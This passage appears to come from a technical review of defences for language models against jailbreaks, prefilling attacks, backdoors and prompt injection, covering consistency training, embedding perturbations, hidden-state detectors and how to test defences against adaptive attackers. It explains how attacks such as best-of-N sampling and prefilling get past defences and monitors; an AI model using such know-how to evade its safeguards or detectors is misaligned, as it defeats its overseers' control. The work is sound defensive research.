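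*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applies a related idea to generative models, but matches individual pairs of prompts instead of distributions. For each pair, training moves the hidden states of a disguised harmful request towards those of the plain request, which the original model is more likely to refuse. Training compares these states only at about six tokens that both prompts share, just before the answer begins.

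With roughly 100 pairs per model, the success rate of known jailbreaks fell to 4 per cent or less on four of five reasoning models. Attackers trained against each defended model had almost no success on three of them. These results are hard to reconcile with the coverage argument, because a hundred examples can hardly represent the variety of natural language. If many disguised prompts lead to the same hidden state, a developer may not need to sample them all. The tests did not include prompts from a diffusion model, so it isn't known whether this method has the weakness that DAT found in the others.

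### What coverage leaves to latent training

DAT itself depends on perturbing continuous vectors. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the diffusion prompts without perturbing their embeddings, Best-of-N succeeded on 88 per cent of behaviours, compared with none after full DAT. GCG succeeded on 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent after full DAT. Sampling natural prompts gives little protection against scrambled text, which is deliberately unnatural, and most of that protection comes from the perturbations.

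Hu and colleagues tested a released LAT model that had not trained on their generated prompts, so its poor result doesn't show that perturbing hidden layers is a mistake. DAT's objective would work just as well with the perturbation added to a hidden state. Training LAT on the same 1,600 prompts would show whether perturbing a deeper layer helps when coverage is equal.

A developer can also widen coverage inside the model, without generating any text. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a defence that adjusts hidden states while the model runs, and trains it on one, two and then three families of jailbreak. The average harmfulness score on the remaining families hardly changed, at 32.3, 29.2 and 29.6 per cent. Training on more known attacks did little to protect against unknown ones, the same failure that Hu and colleagues describe.

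Chen and colleagues simulate the hidden states of a jailbroken model. They start from harmful requests that the model refuses and search for varied directions in its hidden states that change its behaviour strongly and consistently. A small network then learns to push the resulting states back towards refusal and to leave the states from ordinary prompts unchanged. In each round of training, they look for states that the network can't yet correct. On three models and six families of jailbreak, most attack success rates fell below 5 per cent, even though they used no jailbreak prompts in training.

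## What changes when the model handles sequences

Many of these defences began with image classifiers, which take one input of fixed size and return one label, so the defence has a single right answer to protect. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and most prompts have many acceptable answers.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) propose checks for backdoor attacks on translation and dialogue systems. The simplest deletes a word from the input and measures how much the meaning of the output changes. A large change suggests that the word was a trigger. This suits translation, where the output should preserve one meaning, but it suits dialogue less well because two good replies to the same remark can mean different things. A more general check estimates how probable the input is given the output. An insult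 planted by an attacker usually has little to do with the remark it answers, so that probability is low. This check worked against every type of attack they tried.

Sequence models are difficult to defend partly because there is no single right answer. Their inputs, hidden states and probabilities also differ in form from a classifier's, and an attack on them can develop over time.

### Tokens have no small steps

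Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because changing a token means replacing it with a different one. Token numbers in the vocabulary are arbitrary, so moving from entry 5,000 to entry 5,001 might turn "noon" into "gravel". Defenders therefore perturb the token embeddings, which can be changed by small amounts.

*Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) derives this substitution for world models, which are networks that predict how their surroundings will change. Let *P*(*s*) be the model's output for a discrete input *s*, and *e*(*s*) the embedding of *s*. For each neighbouring input *k*, the squared change in output per unit of distance is

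$$\left\| \frac{P(k)-P(s)}{\|e(k)-e(s)\|} \right\|^2$$

If the neighbours are very close and spread evenly in all directions, the average of this quantity approaches ‖*J*‖²/*d*. Here *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the embedding, ‖*J*‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and *d* is the number of dimensions. A gradient penalty on embeddings therefore approximates smoothness between neighbouring inputs.

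A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens leaves a 4,096-dimensional embedding space almost empty, and a token's nearest neighbours may not share its meaning. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which introduced embedding perturbations for text, reports that "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the baseline model, because the two words fit the same sentences. A smoothness penalty strong enough to cover the distance between them would teach the model to ignore their difference in meaning.

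Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings only to improve accuracy, not as a defence. They reasoned that a perturbed embedding matches no word, and they assumed that an attacker could not reach the embedding layer. One version of their method cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39 to 5.91 per cent.

Xhonneux and colleagues later found that training on perturbed embeddings does protect against text attacks, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers an explanation. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, it proves an upper limit on the error under attack. The limit falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how far the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If the matrix stretches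 everything tenfold, an embedding perturbation of size 1 corresponds to an input change of only 0.1. Training could therefore reduce the effect of the perturbations by enlarging the embeddings, without making the model any more robust. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings. The newer paper penalises the variance of the singular values, and reports a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six language models.

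Embedding perturbations still can't represent every change to a text, because they only shift existing vectors, while attackers also insert and delete tokens. For example, no perturbation can turn a 20-token request into a 35-token rewording, which has 15 more vectors.

Speech recognisers avoid the problem of discrete inputs because they take a continuous sound wave, in which a small change is as easy to define as it is in an image. *TransferBreaker* (2026) defends them with a penalty on the squared distance between the hidden representation that the frozen original model produces from the clean recording and the one that the model being trained produces from the attacked recording. For models trained on Polish speech, error rates under attack were higher when the attack had moved the representation further.

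### A hidden state at every layer and position

In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 hidden states, or 131 million numbers. A defence has to select some of these states and combine them.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, studied this choice for activation consistency training, the kind of method that Shah and colleagues later applied to reasoning models. They pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version, which adds jailbreak text or a user's mistaken opinion. Training then minimises

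$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\|\,h_{\ell,t}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{\ell,t}(\text{clean})\,\big\|^2$$

averaged over layers ℓ and matching positions *t*. The clean hidden states come from the original model and stay fixed.

Before training anything, they copied hidden states from clean prompts into the processing of wrapped ones. Without this, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided agreeing with a user's wrong answer 49 per cent of the time. Copying the states at layer 20 alone raised this to 65 per cent, and copying them at every layer raised it to 86 per cent. Training also worked better when it updated all the layers rather than only the second half.

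Choosing which positions to match was harder because the clean and wrapped prompts have different lengths. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues tried to match all positions, so they matched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the jailbreak text comes last, there may be only an end marker to match, but the method still gave some protection in practice.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) matches hidden states on shared text, wherever that text appears. It also tests matching attention weights or the values inside the feed-forward networks instead. All three kinds of training shifted the model's hidden states in similar directions, which suggests that the choice of internal quantity may matter less than the choice of positions. However, most of this analysis used one 4-billion-parameter model.

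Large hidden values are another practical problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports values of 100 to 300 or more, and multiplies the squared differences by 0.0001 to prevent numerical overflow. Its title refers to a different risk, that a model trained to match its own answer to a clean prompt will learn to repeat that answer even when it is bad. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this by using only prompts that the model already handled safely.

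The defence also has to combine its measurements across positions, which is called pooling. Classifiers built from language models often use only the last token's hidden state, but during generation the last position moves with every new token. Averaging in a training penalty would dilute a single sensitive position, just as it diluted short requests in long prompts when Kramár and colleagues tested probes. Taking the maximum would pick out that position, but training would then correct only one position at a time.

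### Confidence at every step

A classifier produces one confidence distribution per input, while a language model produces one per token. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so if a model gives 0.90 to every token it writes, a 10-token output has a probability of 0.35 and a 50-token output has a probability of 0.005. The model was equally confident at each step in both, so a defence that flagged outputs with a low total probability would mostly flag long ones.

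Averaging −ln *p* over the tokens removes the effect of length, but it can hide a short anomalous run. The output in the last row of the table includes a planted ten-token command, and the model gives each token of that command a probability of 0.999.

| Output | Probability of the whole output | Average −ln *p* | Lowest average in any ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
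| 50 tokens at 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 200 tokens at 0.90 | 0.0000000007 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 190 tokens at 0.90, 10 at 0.999 | 0.000000002 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

The command lowers the overall average by only 5 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between texts. Within the command, the average is about a hundred times lower than usual, so a rule applied to short runs, as in ConfGuard, can detect the command.

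With short runs, a longer output is more likely to raise a false alarm because the rule is applied more times. Suppose an ordinary block of ten tokens has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering the rule. A 200-token answer contains 20 separate blocks, so it has about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. For a 2,000-token answer, the chance is 18 per cent. A threshold tuned on short answers will therefore be too sensitive for long ones.

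A low probability for a whole output can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to each of 20 sentences that all mean the ferry leaves at noon. These probabilities add up to 1, so the model has no uncertainty about the time, even though no single sentence is likely. The entropy of a whole output also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts, because it is the sum of the entropies at each step, averaged over the texts the model might write.

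Maloyan proposes a robustness measure for text generation that compares the model's distributions at each step before and after a small change to the prompt. The comparison uses bounded divergences such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2. The results are easy to interpret while the two answers contain the same words. But if one answer begins "At noon" and the other "The ferry", the later distributions are for continuations of different texts, and a large divergence may reflect only a change of phrasing.

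### Each token feeds the next

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an early change can affect everything that follows. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error and the model never recovers, about 40 per cent of 50-token answers will go wrong. A prefilling attack exploits this dependence on earlier tokens by supplying the answer's opening words.

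Matching hidden states on the prompt can't stop a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The prompt is the same with and without that opening, and later tokens can't affect the hidden states of earlier ones, so the states already match and the loss has nothing to correct. Gautam and colleagues found that all their methods for matching internal states had this problem. Output-level training, which teaches the model to give its normal answer despite the attacker's opening, worked better. On two models, it eliminated the extra compliance that prefilling had caused.

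Some researchers instead try to stop disturbances from growing. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) uses a gradient penalty to control errors in a world model's hidden states, and models trained this way earned higher rewards when their input images were noisy. A language model should not suppress every disturbance, though, because adding a word like "not" to a prompt ought to change the rest of the answer.

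Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, limit how far a language model's hidden states can wander across a text. They draw a straight line, *v*, from the final-layer hidden state at the start of a passage to the one at the end. For each token in between, *e*<sub>t</sub> is the part of the state's displacement at right angles to that line. They define

$$V_t = \frac{\|e_t\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

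and penalise steps that break the condition

$$V_{t+1} \le \gamma V_t + \tau$$

where γ is less than 1. With a γ of 0.95 and a τ of 0.01, a deviation of 1 must shrink to 0.96 or less at the next token. A path that starts on the line and always meets the condition never has a deviation above τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2.

On arithmetic word problems and factual questions, this penalty improved accuracy by about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Making the penalty too strict sharply reduced accuracy, in one test from 86.8 per cent with a γ of 0.95 to 28.7 per cent with a γ of 0.8. If every hidden state lay exactly on the line, the model's next-token distribution could depend only on the distance along it, which is far too little information for writing text. Without the division by ‖*v*‖², the model shrank all its hidden states to reduce the penalty, and accuracy fell to 6.3 per cent.

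Nguyen and colleagues did not test their models against attacks. Their condition limits how far a path deviates from its own straight line, so a path that runs straight to a harmful answer incurs no penalty. A defensive version would instead have to limit the distance between the path for a clean prompt and the path for an attacked one.

### Attacks that last many turns

Long conversations give an attacker more attempts. If each turn has an independent 2 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 turns is 64 per cent. Long conversations also make detection more disruptive, since a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per turn would interrupt 22 per cent of honest 50-turn conversations.

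Some evidence suggests that protection can extend to longer attacks. In their paper on WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues describe work by Fu and colleagues in which training on adversarial suffixes of one length protected against quadratically longer ones. But a suffix is a fixed string added to one prompt, whereas an attacker in a conversation can read each reply and change the next message.

Gautam and colleagues ran one of the few tests over many turns, although they studied unstable behaviour rather than a deliberate attack. A simulated user rejects every answer from Gemma-3-27B for 20 turns, and another model scores the frustration in Gemma's replies from 0 to 10. On mathematical puzzles, the average score was 4.50 before training and 0.54 after output-level training. Matching internal states made the behaviour worse. Gautam and colleagues think this method is poorly suited to failures that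 develop in the model's replies, because it compares only positions that the clean and altered prompts share. Output-level training needs only an example of a good reply.

However, the output-level training also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49 to 87 per cent. The model seems to have learned to respond calmly and keep engaging with the user, which is wrong when the request is dangerous.

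Reasoning adds thousands of tokens between the prompt and the answer. Irpan and colleagues used output-level training to cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, but they had turned the model's reasoning off. Similar training might leave the reasoning vulnerable or make it inconsistent with the answer.

When a model uses tools, its input can include instructions from web pages or program output that the user did not write. Maloyan tested defences for such systems in 847 scenarios and reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 per cent. The defences restrict each session to approved tool calls, sign the messages and isolate any code that the model writes. They limit what the system can do regardless of its hidden states, but an attacker may still misuse an approved tool. Harm can also be spread over several steps that each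 look innocent, so checking the safety of each response separately may miss it.

### A gradient penalty at every position

The four designs described from here on are proposals. Published methods cover parts of them, and those parts are credited to their sources.

Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, built something close to the first. Their method, JacHess, penalises how sharply the hidden states at each layer respond to changes in the embeddings, and how much that response curves. For decoder models such as LLaMA-2, it uses the last token's hidden state. Calculating a full Jacobian would be too expensive, so they use random vectors *u* and the identity

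$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u^{\top}J\|^2 = \|J\|^2$$

which holds when the entries of *u* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each random vector requires just one gradient calculation.

With 20 per cent of the input tokens corrupted, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 0.829 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 0.786 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its probabilities also became more accurate, with the average Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) falling from 0.167 to 0.089. The tasks were classification and regression, and no attacker chose the corrupted tokens.

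The proposal is to penalise the sensitivity of a generative model's loss to its hidden states at every position:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{\ell \in S}\sum_{t}\rho_\ell^2\,\big\|\nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}L\big\|^2\Big]$$

This applies the input-gradient penalty that Granziol studied to the hidden states at a chosen set of layers, *S*. Because *L* is the loss over the whole answer, the gradient at an early token includes that token's effect on all later ones. The factor ρ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the typical length of a hidden state at layer ℓ. Without it, the model could lower the penalty by enlarging its hidden states, since layer normalisation would undo the change before it affected the output.

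A few very steep positions could dominate the sum. *RobustVLA* (2025), which trains models to control robots, handles a similar problem by capping its gradient penalty. But once the penalty reaches the cap, it no longer pushes the model to become less sensitive.

One backward pass gives the gradients at every layer and position, but training on those gradients requires a second pass. A training step would probably take two to three times as much computation as usual, and considerably more memory. The model would need no extra computation or memory when in use.

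The main risk of too much smoothing is to factual recall and close reading. Changing "France" to "Finland" in a question about capitals should substantially change the hidden states and the answer. Jukić and Šnajder saw signs of too much smoothing. Penalising curvature in 50 dimensions per layer instead of 10 lowered LLaMA-2's average score from 0.895 to 0.880. Putting the most weight on the least smooth layers gave 0.819, below the 0.868 for ordinary fine-tuning.

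A first experiment could fine-tune three copies of a model of about a billion parameters, one with no penalty, one with a penalty on the last token only, and one with a penalty on every position. The developer would choose penalty strengths that gave the three models similar perplexity on ordinary text, then test them on jailbreaks and on pairs of questions that differ in one word that changes the answer. If the penalty reduced jailbreaks only when it also reduced accuracy on the question pairs, it would have made the model less sensitive to the details of its input rather than safer.

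### Entropy targets for each token

A language model with predictions as uncertain as HAMP's would be useless for writing text, so any entropy target for it has to vary from token to token. Pereyra and colleagues applied a confidence penalty to a language model, but with the same strength at every token.

The proposal is to set the target using a reference model that has not seen the data in question:

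$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\ln p_t(y_t) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\; c\,H(q_t) - H(p_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the distribution of the model in training, *q*<sub>t</sub> is the reference model's distribution after the same text, and *c* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference model has an entropy of 1 nat after "The ferry leaves at" and *c* is 0.5, so the target is 0.5 nats. If the model in training predicts (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), its entropy is 0.06 nats and the penalty is 0.44β. After "The capital of France is", the reference model is almost certain, so the target is close to zero and the model in training can be certain too.

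This would discourage the model from becoming much more confident than the reference model, as it may do on private records or an attacker's planted text. It would do little against jailbreaks. The reference model has to process each training text once, and the developer can store its entropy as one number per token. Calculating the entropies adds little computation.

The reference model may not have learned a rare fact that the main model gets right. The penalty would then lower the main model's confidence in the correct answer, which would harm both recall and calibration. Small changes in token probabilities also add up over a long text, so the model would be less likely to reproduce a passage exactly. That is useful if the passage is a private record, but not if a user has asked for the exact wording of a law.

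To test the idea, a developer could add a set of artificial private records and a backdoor to the fine-tuning data, then compare ordinary training with training that uses a fixed entropy target and training that uses the reference-based one. The comparison should measure how well membership inference works, how well the model recalls rare facts and how often the backdoor works. The backdoor test should include a system that always picks the most likely token, because lower confidence may not help there.

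### Following the hidden state through time

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics tracks the last prompt token's representation through the layers. A detector could also track the representations at one layer from token to token, and look for changes that ordinary text rarely produces.

In this proposal, the developer compresses the hidden states of a few layers to 64 dimensions and trains a linear model to predict each state from the one before, using ordinary conversations. Let *m*<sub>t</sub> be the Mahalanobis length of the prediction error at token *t*, scaled to average 1 on ordinary text. The detector keeps a running total,

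$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - a)$$

and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. Engineers use this rule, known as CUSUM, to detect faults in manufacturing.

Let *a* be 1.5 and the threshold 12. Ordinary tokens lower the total by about 0.5 each, so it stays near zero. Ten tokens with an error of 3 raise it to 15 and trigger the alarm, even though the average error over a 200-token text would be only 1.1. A slow drift with an error of 1.6 per token triggers it after about 120 tokens. The same rule can therefore catch both a short anomalous run and a gradual change.

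With four layers, the detector needs about 2.2 million arithmetic operations per token, more than a linear probe but far fewer than a separate language model. Like other detectors, it can't harm fluency, recall or calibration in the answers it lets through, but it would cause false alarms, because ordinary conversations change abruptly when someone pastes in code, quotes another language or receives the result of a search. Allowing larger errors in those places would reduce the false alarms but make attacks there harder to detect.

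The first test should use conversations in which a jailbreak begins at a known turn. The developer would compare the detector with a probe that takes the highest ten-token average, allowing both the same number of false alarms per conversation. They would then shuffle the hidden states, refit the detector and repeat the test. If the refitted detector did equally well, the order of the states would not be improving detection.

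### Combining the designs

Combining defences doesn't always help. Irpan and colleagues trained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to match hidden states, outputs, or both. With hidden-state matching, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time and the model answered 88.3 per cent of harmless requests. Those figures were 5.7 and 75.5 per cent with output matching, and 6.6 and 75.7 per cent with both. The combination performed almost the same as output matching alone, perhaps because the hidden-state loss had such a small weight. Gautam and colleagues also found no benefit from alternating between different kinds of consistency training or applying one after another.

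A more promising proposal would give each part a different job. Output-level training teaches the model what to write after a disguised request or an attacker's opening. The gradient penalty, applied to the prompt's hidden states, makes that behaviour less sensitive to small changes. The training objective is

$$-\sum_t \ln p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\big) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\Omega_{\text{prompt}}$$

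where *y* is the original model's answer to the clean prompt, and Ω<sub>prompt</sub> is the earlier sum of squared gradients over the prompt's positions. After training, the developer fits the path detector to the finished model, because training will have changed its hidden states. Entropy targets are left out, since they could hide the near-certain runs that a monitor such as ConfGuard looks for.

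The extra computation comes from the second backward pass and from generating fresh answers. The most likely harm is excessive refusal, which output-level training already causes. The gradient penalty might also make the detector less effective by reducing the movements it measures.

A developer could test this by training four models, one with each kind of training, one with both and one with neither, and fitting a detector to each. The developer would need to record which attacks get past the training and which get past the detector, not just how many. If each misses 20 per cent of attacks, 4 per cent will get past both when their failures are independent, but 20 per cent will when they miss the same attacks.

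## What tests would show that a defence holds against an informed attacker

Researchers have tested many of the defences described so far only against attacks that predate them, or against attackers who adapted to them in a limited way. Sceptics think such tests show very little. They argue that for more than a decade, researchers have published defences that looked strong against fixed or weak attacks, and others have then designed attacks that broke them.

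### The record of failed defences

In 2013 and 2014, two research groups showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Defences soon followed, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them, including defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that some defences only hid the gradients that attackers follow to find harmful changes to an image. Those changes still existed, and an attacker could find them by searching in another way.

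The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which searches for new perturbations throughout training, lasted better. Nasr and colleagues write that only this kind of training, not training on a fixed collection of attacks, has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of perturbation it searches over. That counts in favour of latent and continuous adversarial training, which both run such a search.

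Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences for language models, including circuit breakers, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against old lists of malicious prompts, or a general-purpose search such as GCG run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

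Only one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, circuit breakers, acts on hidden states, so their headline figure is weaker evidence about the defences in dispute here than it appears. Most of the others add instructions to the prompt, train on examples of malicious text or scan the text with a separate classifier. They tested no latent adversarial training, no probe on hidden states and no defence based on confidence. They also used different benchmarks for different defences and warn that the figures are not comparable.

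The failure of circuit breakers still matters because it can't be due to memorising old jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, but Zou and colleagues trained them on harmful answers and left out the prompts that might elicit those answers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls tests with adaptive attacks a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and lists other defences based on hidden states that have failed such tests.

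Research on backdoors has similar problems. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Its introduction states that defences almost never face an attacker who knows about them, but by its own count about 58 per cent of the papers considered one. About 73 per cent tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent used ImageNet, a much larger and harder dataset. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs.

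Abad and colleagues then tested 15 of the defences on images. Metasift, which tries to pick out clean training data, cut attack success to 1 per cent or less on ImageNet and kept accuracy between 66 and 80 per cent, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12 per cent. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-100 poisoned, the backdoor still worked 80 per cent of the time after spectral signatures, a defence that removes training examples with unusual hidden states. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

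Abad and colleagues produced these failures with five published attacks that they did not tailor to each defence, so the failures did not require an informed attacker. They also ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are.

### Specifying the attacker

A test has to specify what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the attacker may have the weights and every hidden state, only the model's outputs and their probabilities, or only the generated text. A defence that hides or alters probabilities should also be tested against an attacker who never uses them. At every level, the attacker should know how the defence works.

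The test also has to specify what the attacker may change, because this can determine which defence is more robust. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares a new regulariser with adversarial training. The two were equally robust under a small limit on the total length of the perturbation, but when the limit applied to the change in each input value instead, adversarial training was 35 points more accurate than the regulariser at one setting.

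A test's result also depends on the space in which distance is measured. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) tests classifiers on images altered by moving through the latent space of a separate generative model, which changes what the image shows and not just its pixels. The classifiers that best resisted these changes tended to be the most accurate, and were not necessarily those that resisted small pixel changes. Anyone who claims that a defence is "robust in latent space" therefore needs to specify which model's latent space they mean and how far the attacker may move in it.

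Nasr and colleagues would give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They think a defence has no real computational security if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in 24 hours. A developer may still care how much computing an attack takes, since an attack that needs a day of it will deter some people. A test can measure both if it records the computing used for each successful attack and continues well beyond the point where a casual attacker would give up.

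Tests should include human attackers. In image research, a short program could break defences more reliably than a person could, but automated attacks on language models are slow and need careful tuning. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence can therefore survive an automated search and still fail against people, although this result doesn't show that one person is better than one program, because hundreds of people worked on the same tasks.

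### Counting complete successes

An attacker facing a detector must get the harmful answer and evade detection in the same attempt. Multiplying the separate success rates for these two steps, as in the tests of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, can give the wrong rate for achieving both together.

The evaluator should therefore record both outcomes for each attempt. With *n* harmful requests and up to *K* attempts at each, the success rate is

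$$S(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{for some } t \le K:\; u_{it} = 1 \text{ and } d_{it} = 0\big]$$

where *u*<sub>it</sub> is 1 if attempt *t* at request *i* produced a useful harmful answer, and *d*<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the detector caught it. The bold 1 counts a request as broken if at least one attempt met both conditions. This adds the detector to the usual definition of success, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) set out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

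If the developer bans users after several alarms, the test should include that rule. An attacker whose first 20 attempts all set off the detector might be banned before making another.

### Success as the budget grows

The number of attempts can change the result completely. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

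The defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, yet an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through.

Some requests are harder than others, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance of success vary between requests. The table compares three defences. In the third, one request in ten succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts and the others never succeed, which gives an average chance of 1 per cent per attempt.

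| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% for every request | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10% for a tenth of requests, 0% for the rest | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

The first and third defences look identical after one attempt, but by 100 attempts the first is far worse. Only the full curve, from one attempt to the most the evaluator can run, shows this difference. These figures don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure, whose chances should improve with each attempt.

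Nguyen and colleagues found large effects of this kind in tests on small open models. One attack's success rate was 32 points higher than another's under the first limits on attempts, but 50 points lower after the limits changed. The change also reduced the number of places where one of the two attacks could start its search, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three scoring methods found a harmful answer. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary randomness setting, an automatic judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for 42 per cent. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. A test that gives an attack 100 attempts should also send the plain request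 100 times, to measure how often repetition alone succeeds.

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail occasionally. If attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A test with that result therefore rules out success rates much above 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out 2 per cent. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a success. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini on 40 requests after training it with CAPO, no attack succeeded, but for each attack that result is still consistent with a success rate of about 7 per cent.

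This calculation is valid only if future attempts resemble the ones in the test. A new kind of attack can succeed much more often, no matter how many trials of the old kind failed.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A developer should set aside some types of attack for testing before training begins, and not use them to choose layers, perturbation bounds or thresholds. Holding out individual prompts isn't enough, because prompts from the same generator share a style. When distributional adversarial training was compared with competing defences, most of its advantage came from test prompts generated by the same method as its training data.

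*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that held-out attacks test whether a defence generalises across a stated range, while adaptive attacks, which target the finished defence, test whether it has changed where the model is vulnerable. For example, a model that no longer relies on its refusal feature may resist every jailbreak that suppresses that feature but still have a new weakness. Old jailbreaks would not reveal this weakness, because nobody had a reason to look for it before.

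The renewed attack should target whatever the defence relies on, such as a probe's score, the runs of high confidence that ConfGuard looks for or a prompt's path through the layers. If the attacker fails, the developer should report what the attacker tried, since a short or careless attempt would fail too.

### Checking the scorer

Most tests use another program to decide which answers are harmful, and the choice of program can affect the results more than the choice of defence. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same kinds of attack in three ways. An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7 per cent of the time when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. On one target model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers checked had only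 translated the request back into English.

No scorer was the strictest in every case. A fine-tuned classifier found no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the language-model judge found successes in 37 per cent of cases. Without reliable human labels, we can't tell which scorer is wrong.

Comparing defences makes the problem worse, because a defence can change how a model writes as well as what it will answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that work well on one model's outputs are less reliable on outputs from other models and defences. Attacks can also produce distorted text that is rare in a judge's training data. If a judge misses twice as many harmful answers from one defended model as from another, the first will look safer than it should in the comparison. Models trained with circuit breakers are an obvious case to check, because they often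 produce broken text under attack.

An attacker who optimises against an automatic judge may also find harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A practical rule would be to have people label a random sample of answers from every defended model, without knowing which defence produced each one. The sample must include answers that the judge marked as safe, because checking only the apparent successes would not reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

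### The cost to honest users

A defence should also be tested without an attack. Abad and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and running time with the defence in place and no backdoor present, because some defences damaged clean models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for systems that use tools, measuring how much useful work the protected system still does, how much time the monitor adds and how often the system asks a person to approve an action. The number of requests matters because a person who gets too many may stop reading them.

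For a language model, the developer should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous, as well as its general knowledge, factual recall and the quality of its long answers. These measurements belong on the same graph as the attack results, because a defence can gain robustness simply by refusing more requests.

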